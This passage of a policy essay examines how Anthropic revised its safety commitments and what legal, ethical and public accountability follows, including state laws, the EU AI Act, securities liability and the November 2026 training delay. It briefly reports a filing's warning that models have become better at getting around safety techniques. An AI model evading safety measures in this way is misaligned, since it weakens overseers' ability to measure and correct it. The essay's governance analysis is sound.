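The statute's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk isn't limited to the official framework, so it also covers statements about the RSP. If Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report to have safeguards that it did not have, California could punish it for the false claim, though the state could not make Anthropic keep the commitments in the RSP.

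### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Two more state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and could do more than larger fines to settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because auditors can see test results that watchdog groups can't.

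Unlike California's law, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever thresholds they have set themselves. A European regulator can therefore ask whether a threshold is adequate, as well as whether the company followed it.

Williams and Freund note that a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to meet this duty. Its safety chapter commits signatories to write a framework, follow it and send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days. METR has since published an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which is based mainly on that chapter and which any developer may copy. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission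 has been able to fine companies that breach them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules also affect how much credit Anthropic should get for the Risk Reports it introduced when it dropped the pause. Williams and Freund found the information in them broadly consistent with what companies are already expected to provide under the EU code and California's quarterly reporting. But Anthropic publishes its reports, whereas companies send their California summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

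### Promises to investors

When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave investors a right to sue over what it had told them about safety. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses if a company's registration statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company can still stay silent on many subjects if its silence doesn't make its other statements misleading, so *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) overstates the duty when it describes such filings as documents in which a company is "legally bound to tell the whole truth".

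Anthropic's S-1 filing is far gloomier than a typical company announcement. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), about 94 of its roughly 300 pages list risks to the business. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warns that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

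These warnings are useful to the public, and they also protect the company. An investor who has read that Anthropic may lose the ability to measure whether its models are aligned can hardly claim that the company guaranteed safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing, along with its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, a position that matches the revised RSP.

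Courts are reluctant to punish companies for aspirational statements. They often call such language "puffery", meaning claims too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2017, for example, the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a lawsuit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who argued that the company's ethics code was misleading because its chief executive had broken it. The court treated the code as a statement of how people at the company ought to behave, not a claim that they always did.

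Specific statements about safety are riskier. After an explosion killed 29 workers at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about its safety record, including its accident rates, and a federal judge allowed the case to go ahead. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a company may be liable even for a sincere opinion if it leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion and the omission would mislead a reasonable investor.

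Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's structure on its cover as consistent with its "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. A court would probably treat that as puffery. Anthropic made a much more specific statement in its November prospectus when it said it had met its automated research threshold. That statement includes a judgement about future models, so under *Omnicare* the evidence behind the judgement could matter.

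In 1995 Congress gave listed companies some protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore can't use that protection for its November prospectus, although it can for later forecasts. Judges have developed a similar rule, under which clear warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading, and Anthropic gave many warnings.

Investors can recover only financial losses. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard and its share price rose, shareholders would have no loss to claim, however dangerous the change was for everyone else. Some might even object that the company spends too much on safety, though Anthropic told them to expect safety to affect its business. Lansing quotes its warning that the regulation it supports could "slow our growth".

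Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over this balance, so the public can't use it to enforce a safety commitment. In a listed company, the stake must be at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

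In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) notes that the filing shows who has the power to pause a release. He urges investors to test whether that power would hold if the company missed a revenue target. A lawsuit could settle this only after the company had missed the target and decided whether to pause.

### A threshold raised the week before release

A hypothetical developer's California framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons. The developer's new model scores 60%, and the safeguards aren't ready. On 1 March 2027 the developer raises the threshold to 70%. A week later it releases the model without the safeguards.

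| Route | Is raising the threshold a violation? | What could be a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | Probably not, if the developer announces it | Advertising the old threshold after 1 March |
| SB 53 | Probably not | Skipping the framework's own amendment procedure, or failing to publish a justification by 31 March |
| EU AI Act | Possibly, if the new threshold leaves serious risks unaddressed | For a company that signed the code, failing to notify the AI Office by 8 March |
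| Securities law | Not by itself | Misleading investors about the threshold, if they lose money as a result |

Under SB 53 the developer would have to comply with the framework as it stood on release day, and by then the model would be under the new threshold. The public might not see the new framework, or the reasons for it, until 23 days after the release. The report due on release day would have to summarise the risk assessment and its results, so an attentive reader might notice the score of 60% and compare it with the old threshold.

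The developer's staff would have to be careful about what they said in the meantime. If a spokesperson told reporters that the model was "below our threshold for extra safeguards" without mentioning that the threshold had moved that week, the statement would be literally true but could still be misleading. California's attorney general might have a better case over that statement than over the change itself.

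The developer might also have broken the old rule before amending it. If its framework applied the 50% threshold to internal use, and employees were using the model widely in February, raising the threshold in March would not excuse the earlier breach.

If the threshold had appeared only in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic's RSP thresholds do, California would not have required the developer to give a justification. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to the spokesperson.

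## What happens to accountability when a threshold is revised?

A developer that raises a threshold a week before a release may not break any American law. The consequences then depend mostly on how people react, and each way of reading the commitment leads to a different complaint.

| Reading | Charge when the company revises | What would answer the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Binding pledge | The company broke its word | Consent from the people it promised, or an admission and some amends |
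| Guarantee | The product is unsafe | Evidence about the model itself |
| Revisable policy | The change may be a bad one | Reasons, and a comparison of the old and new rules |
| Marketing | Nothing new, since the company never meant it | A costly decision it would not otherwise have made |

All four complaints followed Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026. Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". Eliezer Yudkowsky saw it as confirming his rule that such promises fail "as soon as the bill comes due", and wrote that he could recall only one exception. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee, wanted people to judge the new policy. Mowshowitz reports that Thomas invited critics to run experiments that would cast doubt on the company's risk reports, and said he could name three significant complaints himself but expected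 to see none of them on X.

The guarantee reading is harder to find in pure form. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026, came close when it cited weakened pledges and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It also cited the company's race to build self-improving AI, so the pledges were only part of its evidence. Anthropic kept its existing protections when it made the revision in February, and the Claude that people were using did not become more dangerous overnight. The revision affected what the company might release later.

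A company can easily answer one of these charges with the reply to another. Anthropic's defenders mostly argued that the new policy would have better consequences, while its critics talked about duty, so neither side rebutted the other. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz noticed this difference at the time.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, and no one has shown that the company was already required to pause when it did so. Jared Kaplan said he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

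The disagreement is about whether Anthropic was free to withdraw its commitment. Normally, only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Anthropic had reserved a right to amend its policy, so its defenders can say that it promised only to follow the policy in force and to change it by the proper process. But the company had also led some people to expect more.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates several duties that arise when someone creates an expectation. People must take due care not to create false expectations that would cause others significant loss if they relied on them. If they create one, even carelessly, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough. If a speaker deliberately gives an assurance to someone who wants it, and both understand this, the speaker must do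 what they said they would unless the other person releases them or some special justification applies.

Thomas conceded a good deal on due care. He wrote that many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they now look, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement".

Anthropic gave a warning, though it could have come sooner. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025. Three months later, the company repeated the old commitment in version 2.2. The board had not approved anything by then, and companies can't announce every idea that employees discuss. Still, someone who took a job at Anthropic that summer because of the commitment to pause might reasonably have wanted to know that the policy's main adviser was trying to remove it.

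Anthropic's duty to keep its commitment depends on who is complaining. Habryka asked Anthropic employees directly whether the policy would bind the company, and says they told him it would. If he remembers correctly, they gave him an assurance in Scanlon's full sense, and he never released them from it. A newspaper reader who had never heard of the pause before February received no such assurance. So Anthropic probably broke a promise to some specialists, but for most of the public it changed a policy they knew little about.

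Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, more broadly accused Anthropic of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation. Thomas partly agreed about recruitment, though he thought earlier talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disagreed about regulation because he understood the aim as showing that if-then rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

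The accusation about regulation matters most for people outside the field. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the commitment deprived the public of a law it might otherwise have had, and the company then withdrew the commitment. The experiments on environmental programmes suggest that such an effect is possible, but nobody has shown that any government held back from regulating because of Anthropic's policy.

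### Karnofsky's three arguments

Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions on their merits, without presuming that a change is bad because it loosens something. He says "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," but he doesn't think every policy should be hard to change. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known that people would treat later changes as dishonourable.

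This works well for changes whose merits outsiders can see, such as a new interval between tests, but less well for the removal of the pause. Anthropic's case for removing it depended on forecasts of what rivals would do and how much good the company could do by keeping up with them. Anthropic has private information on both subjects and a large financial interest in the conclusion. A firm pledge was useful because outsiders didn't have to trust the company's judgement. They do have to trust it if the company can drop a pledge whenever its leaders find a good enough argument. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent".

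Karnofsky also argues that the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that protections were on track, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

Later events that year are consistent with his account. In November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, but by then meeting it no longer forced the company to stop anything. Anthropic might have resisted that conclusion if the old consequences had still applied. But the threshold was hard to measure even without those consequences, since METR had thought it plausible in the summer that the models had already crossed it.

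Anthropic could in principle also have dealt with the pressure by keeping the pause and letting an outsider judge the threshold. Governments give the final decision on a drug to someone other than its maker, because the maker has every reason to find it safe. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still experimental, that an unreasonable reviewer could do the company a lot of harm, and that many potential reviewers have social or financial ties to its staff. These are good reasons for caution about handing over the decision, but they don't show that dropping the pause was the only remedy.

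His last argument is that one company slowing down by itself does not help. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that its model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. He thinks a pause in that zone would look like crying wolf and would help rivals recruit staff and raise money. Williams and Freund, by contrast, think a pause could have credibly shown that Anthropic believed the risks were serious, and could have pushed others to address the collective problem.

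The closest thing to a test came on 30 November, when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and its shares rose about 7% at the market's opening (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise suggests that Anthropic could have kept a commitment to short delays without losing investors' support. But Karnofsky was writing about pauses that might last for years, and a six-week delay is little evidence of how investors would react to those.

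### Right to change, and still accountable

Mowshowitz and Habryka accept much of this. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic is trying to do, and thought the company should never have published it. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not because of the policy. He thinks a company that stopped for that reason would look as if it had accidentally sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back. He and Mowshowitz still say Anthropic must answer for the broken promise.

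Their position is consistent if we separate making the promise from withdrawing it. On this view, Anthropic's mistake was to promise too much in 2023 and let its employees vouch for the promise over the next two years. The criticism came in February 2026 only because people found out then.

Habryka and Mowshowitz ask for fairly little. Habryka says Anthropic should stop using the word "committed" and write that it is "intending" to do things. Mowshowitz agrees, and objects to Kaplan's statement that the company is "committed to doing as well or better" than its competitors on catastrophic risk if they all transparently do the right thing. Giving up the word doesn't compensate anyone who relied on the old policy. But if people discount Anthropic's promises from now on, the company will find it harder to make agreements with rivals and governments, and it says such cooperation would allow it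 to do more.

Williams and Freund, who came to accept the revision after studying it closely, compared three options:

- Anthropic could keep the commitment and actually pause, which by its own reasoning would leave it behind.
- It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came. It would then have a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot.
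- It could drop the commitment openly, give its reasons and offer more transparency in return.

They preferred the third option. They also had less to lose than Habryka, because they had never thought a pause was likely. Their comparison is persuasive for the options it covers, but it omits replacing the pause with a smaller, firmer commitment. They suggest examples themselves, including minimum staffing for safety goals and required board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. Anthropic could have adopted either without depending on its rivals.

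They also point out that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic must, by its own logic, campaign hard for regulation, and in March they thought its efforts fell short. This criticism comes from the revisable-policy reading. It is more specific than a charge of betrayal, and Anthropic can answer it by campaigning harder.

### The edit of May 2025

Anthropic loosened a security rule nine months before it dropped the pause, and the earlier change attracted far less attention. It took effect on 14 May 2025 in version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic described as "a minor revision" that amended a footnote.

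This change removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. The term covered employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the launch. He couldn't tell how many employees had this kind of access, but guessed that it might be a large share of the technical staff. The exclusion could matter even if all of them were honest, because hackers often gain access by breaking into an insider's account. He also found the timing suspicious, because Anthropic would have had little reason to change the standard that week if its security had already met it.

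Greenblatt didn't claim to know that Anthropic had broken its rules. For example, the company might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. He also thought that other developers had worse security commitments. Anthropic's explanation was that theft of the weights accounted for little of the danger from amateurs seeking weapons, the risk these protections mainly addressed.

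Karnofsky's 2026 account partly supports both sides. He says people had disagreed about whether ASL-3 security was supposed to stop sophisticated employees, and he thought that goal unrealistic in the time available. So the edit settled a real ambiguity, but in favour of the easier interpretation and just before Anthropic needed to comply.

The footnote also became part of a later dispute about whether Anthropic was complying with its policy. The dispute concerned whether people who work in data centres could steal Claude's weights. One reply on Anthropic's behalf was that the May edit put this threat outside the policy's scope. The critic answered that nobody he had consulted thought "insiders" could include employees of another company.

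Few people outside specialist forums seem to have noticed the edit, and even someone looking for weakened commitments that week could miss it. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) accuses the company of dropping a different promise, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The article does not mention the insiders, but a reader raised them in the comments.

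Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. It later said that the current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the company had originally promised to define the warning-sign tests as well. Anthropic's main version history did not highlight this change, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it. When Lovely asked what a commitment meant if the company could retract it without public scrutiny, a spokesperson said that Anthropic had a defined process for updates and followed it rigorously.

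That answers a question about procedure. A company can follow every step of its amendment process without anyone outside learning what it changed.

### Does it pay to keep quiet?

The three changes below drew very different reactions.

| Change | How Anthropic disclosed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor clause, October 2024 | A footnote, missing from the change log's list of notable changes | None of the seven news reports compared earlier mentioned it in February 2026 |
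| Sophisticated insiders, May 2025 | A short note and a marked-up copy | Criticism on specialist forums |
| Pause commitment, February 2026 | A public announcement and an interview with TIME | National news coverage, and accusations of betrayal that continued into November |

Anthropic received the most criticism for the change it publicised most. That change, removing the pause, was also the biggest of the three and coincided with the company's dispute with the Pentagon, so the table can't show how much of the criticism was due to the publicity.

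In *Stealing Thunder*, a study of corporate crises by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), people who read about a company in trouble found it more credible if it had disclosed the problem itself than if they learned about it from someone else. An AI company that hides a revised threshold therefore risks losing more credibility if someone else reveals the change than if it had announced the change itself.

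But the risk of staying silent may be worth taking. Suppose that a company loses twice as much goodwill when someone exposes a change as when the company announces it. The company still loses less goodwill on average by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below one half. The chance that a national newspaper will notice a changed footnote in a long technical policy is surely much lower.

Readers are more likely to notice changes when a developer publishes a marked-up copy of the revised document than when it simply replaces the old one. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy for every version since 3.1, so anyone can see its later edits. Greenblatt praised the company for the page where it lists its updates but criticised what he found there.

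Critics can also discourage companies from being open about revisions. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened" its pledges, but its organisers' example was the February revision, which the company had explained to a national magazine on the day it took effect. "Quietly" describes the May 2025 edit much better. If critics use the same word for both, companies have less reason to announce their changes.

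Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for saying in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, which he considered "especially better than silently changing the RSP right before a release", but he still criticised the withdrawal for thousands of words. Karnofsky fears that this sort of reaction makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks such anger was always what enforced the promises. Both effects are probably real, and critics can reduce the conflict by reserving their harshest criticism for changes that a company tried to hide.

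### Experiments on people who change position

Political scientists have measured how much public approval leaders lose by going back on their word. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked Americans about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. In one version, the US president stays out. In another, he threatens to push back the invaders and then does nothing. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat. The invasion succeeds in both versions, so the difference comes from the broken threat rather than the outcome.

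By the same logic, a developer that never promised to pause should draw less criticism than one that promised and withdrew, even if both go on to build the same model. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for not taking safety seriously. A company could conclude from this that it should promise less.

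Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, found that a president who backed down lost much less support if he explained that new information had changed his mind. Some of Anthropic's staff gave this kind of explanation. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would look like by now. But Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that he wanted the change mainly to fix flaws in the design. His explanation may be more candid, but the study suggests it would do less to limit the loss of support.

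Leaders seem to be judged more harshly for reversing a position if they first justified it in moral terms. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) reports 15 studies with 5,552 participants. In a typical study, all participants read about a political or business leader who had changed position on an issue, then rated the leader. Some were told that the original position was a matter of moral principle, and others that it was a practical judgement, for example about the economy.

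Participants thought the leaders who had started from a moral principle were more hypocritical and no more courageous, and generally saw them as less effective and less worthy of support. The effect was larger among people who disliked the leader's new position, but it persisted among those who fully agreed with it. The researchers attribute the effect to people hearing a moral stance as a stronger commitment, one that a leader should not break.

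Habryka reacted much like the participants who agreed with the new position. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but condemned the company anyway. The research also suggests that people will judge Anthropic more harshly for a revision than they would a rival that presents its framework as ordinary risk management, because Anthropic has described safety as its reason for existing. However, the participants were judging individual leaders and had just read about both positions. Most of the public never knew Anthropic's first position well enough to notice the contrast.

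In *Corporate Hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) told people about a fictitious firm's statement on social responsibility and about conduct that contradicted it. People thought the firm more hypocritical when they read the statement before the conduct than when they read it after. A safety framework always comes years before the decision that tests it, so a company that publishes one risks the harsher judgment if its conduct contradicts the framework.

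None of these researchers studied AI companies or compared an announced revision with a hidden one that someone later exposed. That comparison would be the most useful for judging how to treat companies that revise their thresholds.

### Losing the alarm

Chris Painter worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises too slowly to set off alarms. He liked the new policy's emphasis on transparent reports and public goals, but in TIME's paraphrase, the old thresholds could "temporarily halt" development.

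A threshold that triggers a pause helps people who can't follow the technical details. A reporter or a senator can see whether and when the company stopped, and ask why or why not. With risk reports published every few months, someone has to read each one, compare it with the last and notice that the company sounds more worried. Williams and Freund similarly expect that if Anthropic published a report finding the risk unacceptably high and released the model anyway, the reaction would be much weaker than if it had broken a commitment to pause.

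Karnofsky doubts that the alarm would have worked, because Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections without convincing evidence that the risk was high. People may learn to ignore an alarm that goes off in such conditions.

Anthropic still has thresholds, but when it met one in November, it disclosed this in a long prospectus and nothing stopped as a result. Opposition to self-improving AI was growing by then, but the critics were responding to a year of events, and probably few people outside the field could name the day Anthropic crossed the threshold. This is roughly what Painter was worried about.

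His concern also applies to the wording of policies. Removing a commitment to pause in one step gives people an event to react to, but a company may end up in the same place without making headlines if it widens an exception, narrows a list of attackers and redefines a threshold over two years.

### What has followed so far

Customers did not visibly punish Anthropic for the revision. In March 2026, shortly after it, the Center for AI Safety reported that more than a million new users had recently been joining each day. The company's stand against the Pentagon may have attracted some of them.

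The largest organised reaction came nine months later. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced *The MisAnthropic Statement* in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while promoting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

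The signatories include the founder of PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Verdon almost certainly didn't want Anthropic to pause. But both men can agree that the company's conduct doesn't match its reputation, and someone can make that charge of hypocrisy without believing in the original promise. This breadth helped the statement attract attention, but it makes the signatures poor evidence of what the signatories think about the pause. Someone could have signed because of the lobbying or the race to automate research, without considering the February revision.

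*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. By then, Anthropic's share sale had raised more than $81 billion, the most in history.

Two other events are easy to mistake for consequences of the revision. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). On the day of the share sale, he joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters who were demanding a ban on self-improving AI. Coxon and the protesters objected to the race between AI companies. The pause commitment was supposed to restrain that race, so its removal may have added to their anger, but public accounts of their demands don't mention the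 removal.

The revision's clearest harm to Anthropic is the loss of allies. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that prominent people in AI safety who once sympathised with the company now see it as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Nolan describes several causes for the split, including Anthropic's size and its work on automating research, so the broken pledge doesn't fully explain it.

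The criticism may have had some effect. Two days after that article appeared, Anthropic announced the delay to its next model. It was already moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from its model-building teams to work such as alignment and security. Dario Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay. He may have been responding to critics, to the company's own tests, or to both. If critics did contribute, they helped bring about the kind of delay that the old commitment had never produced, even though Anthropic had no general pause commitment at the time.

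It is less clear whether other developers have followed Anthropic in loosening their terms. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers accused all four companies of "moving the goalposts" but still ranked Anthropic first for safety, with a C+. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, signed the November statement four months later. His signature is consistent with the ranking, because the company ranked first can still be unsafe.

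The order of events suggests that Anthropic's February revision did not cause the others, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both already replaced their original halt clauses by April 2025. OpenAI is more likely to have imitated Anthropic's competitor clause of October 2024, since it added its own six months later. But Karnofsky and METR had been recommending such clauses since 2023, so OpenAI could have got the idea from them or from its own lawyers.

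Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* announcement credits the original policy with encouraging other companies to adopt similar standards. If rivals copied Anthropic when it tightened its rules, they may also copy it when it loosens them, as Williams and Freund feared. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have cited the February revision as a reason for weakening its own framework.

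## How can a reader tell what a company has committed to?

A person doesn't have to understand AI to work out how far a safety promise commits a company. Seven questions do most of the work:

1. What triggers the promise? A named ability or a test result is much clearer than "if the risks become too high".
2. Who decides whether the model has reached the trigger? If the company does, ask whether it publishes enough for anyone to disagree.
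3. What does the company do then? People use "pause" both for stopping training and for delaying a release, and these have very different effects.
4. How long does it last? "Until we are satisfied" is not a date.
5. Which version is in force? In August, Bernie Sanders quoted a promise that Anthropic had dropped in February.
6. Who may change it, and how much notice do they have to give?
7. Who outside the company can check?

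A reader can also look at the verbs. "We delayed" reports an action and "we will" makes a promise. "We hope to" does neither, and "companies should" is a proposal for others to act on. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, is a good test case because it contains all four kinds of statement.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

Amodei described three delays, one of which was to pretraining, the initial stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. In a passage included in StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic therefore moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied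 with its progress by then, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story published by ABC News.

The other two delays concerned models that Anthropic had already trained. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei described that limit in the past tense, so the company may already have lifted it.

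Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The table applies some of the questions to this promise and to the two delays that were still under way.

| | Training delay | Release pause | 14-day wait |
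|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Alignment and security fall short of Anthropic's new standard | Misuse classifiers aren't good enough for more capable models | Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier" |
| Action | Postpone pretraining of the next model | Hold back new frontier models from general release | Keep the model out of research on making later models more capable |
| Duration | At least six weeks, into January | Until the classifiers improve | 14 days |
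| Status on 30 November | Under way | Under way | Promised, as a trial |
| Outside check | Evaluators working inside the company might see the schedule | Anyone would notice a new model on sale | Evaluators might see how staff use the model |

In all three cases Anthropic decides whether the trigger applies, and it can change its mind. Amodei published the essay on his own website and called the measures "first steps" that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Anthropic did not add them to its Responsible Scaling Policy, so that policy's amendment rules don't cover the 14-day wait, and Anthropic could probably end the trial without telling anyone.

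The training delay was not really a conditional commitment when it began, because nobody outside Anthropic knew about the higher standard until the company announced that it had fallen short. A commitment is useful mainly because the company makes it before knowing what keeping it will require. The possible extension in January is closer to a conditional commitment because it has a condition and an action, but the condition depends on whether Anthropic itself is satisfied.

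Even the dates are imprecise, because Amodei gave only the month in which Anthropic had originally planned to start. If the planned date was 30 November, six weeks would take it to 11 January, so any start from that day on is consistent with the announcement. A start before 1 January clearly isn't. Whether a start between those dates is consistent depends on which day in November the company had planned.

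A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes asked whether anyone could tell if Anthropic's delay was safety-washing. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the following weeks on post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves. In that case, it would have given up very little. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone would blow the whistle. He may be right, but whistleblowers are a poor substitute for a published schedule, because outsiders need to know the original plan to measure a delay, and nobody outside Anthropic had seen it.

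Anthropic's staff transfers are easier to describe but were only partly complete. Nolan reported that dozens of technical staff had already switched to safety and security work, in addition to the group of more than 100 that was moving in November. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, wrote that Anthropic "plans to reassign" the larger group. Someone who read only her article would think Anthropic had just promised these transfers, when they had already begun.

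The broadest if-then statement in Amodei's essay is in a parenthesis. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". The trigger is Anthropic's own belief, so Anthropic judges whether it has been met, and "stop" could mean stopping training, releases or the whole business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to take the position that careful work can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. If so, the people who would have to conclude that AI can't be built safely have a strong reason not to.

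### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve the next one. Anthropic's own trial wait is less than 15 days. Channel News Asia pointed out that this was shorter than Amodei recommended, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, which compares news coverage of the delay. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI education group, objected that even 60 to 90 days was "too fast".

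The two rules differ in what triggers a wait and how long it lasts. The proposed law would apply to a "significantly" more powerful model, while Anthropic's trial applies to each model that advances the frontier, which could include smaller improvements. Anthropic might therefore wait more often than the law would require, but each wait would be much shorter.

It is also unclear whether "frontier" refers to Anthropic's best model or the industry's. If a new Claude were Anthropic's best model but weaker than one from OpenAI or Google, the company could argue either way about whether the wait applied. The research exemption is also open to interpretation. Anthropic could presumably use a new model straight away to look for security flaws, or to repair software that its capability researchers rely on, since neither job is "aimed at" making the next model more capable.

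A company acting alone has a reason to choose a shorter wait than the one it wants for everyone, because its rivals won't be waiting. Anthropic might still learn from the trial whether such a rule is workable, and Lotz reports that Amodei called the trial a small first step. But a reader who remembers only that Anthropic supports a waiting period of up to 90 days will greatly overestimate what the company has agreed to do.

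### Training or release?

Reporters writing about the same essay on the same day gave different accounts of what Anthropic had delayed. The table also includes the opening of TechCrunch's report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), and the summary of a CNN story by Eadicicco.

| Report | What the headline says Anthropic delayed | What the text says |
|---|---|---|
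| ABC News (AP) | Training of its latest model | Pretraining |
| Lotz (Axios, morning) | Training | Pretraining, with paused launches listed separately |
| Lotz (Axios, afternoon) | Training | Pretraining only |
| Slashdot (TechCrunch) | Its next model | Pretraining |
| Deutscher (SiliconANGLE) | Nothing | "Paused the development", then pretraining near the end |
| Nolan (Fortune) | Its next model, or that model's release | Release in the first sentence, training in the second |
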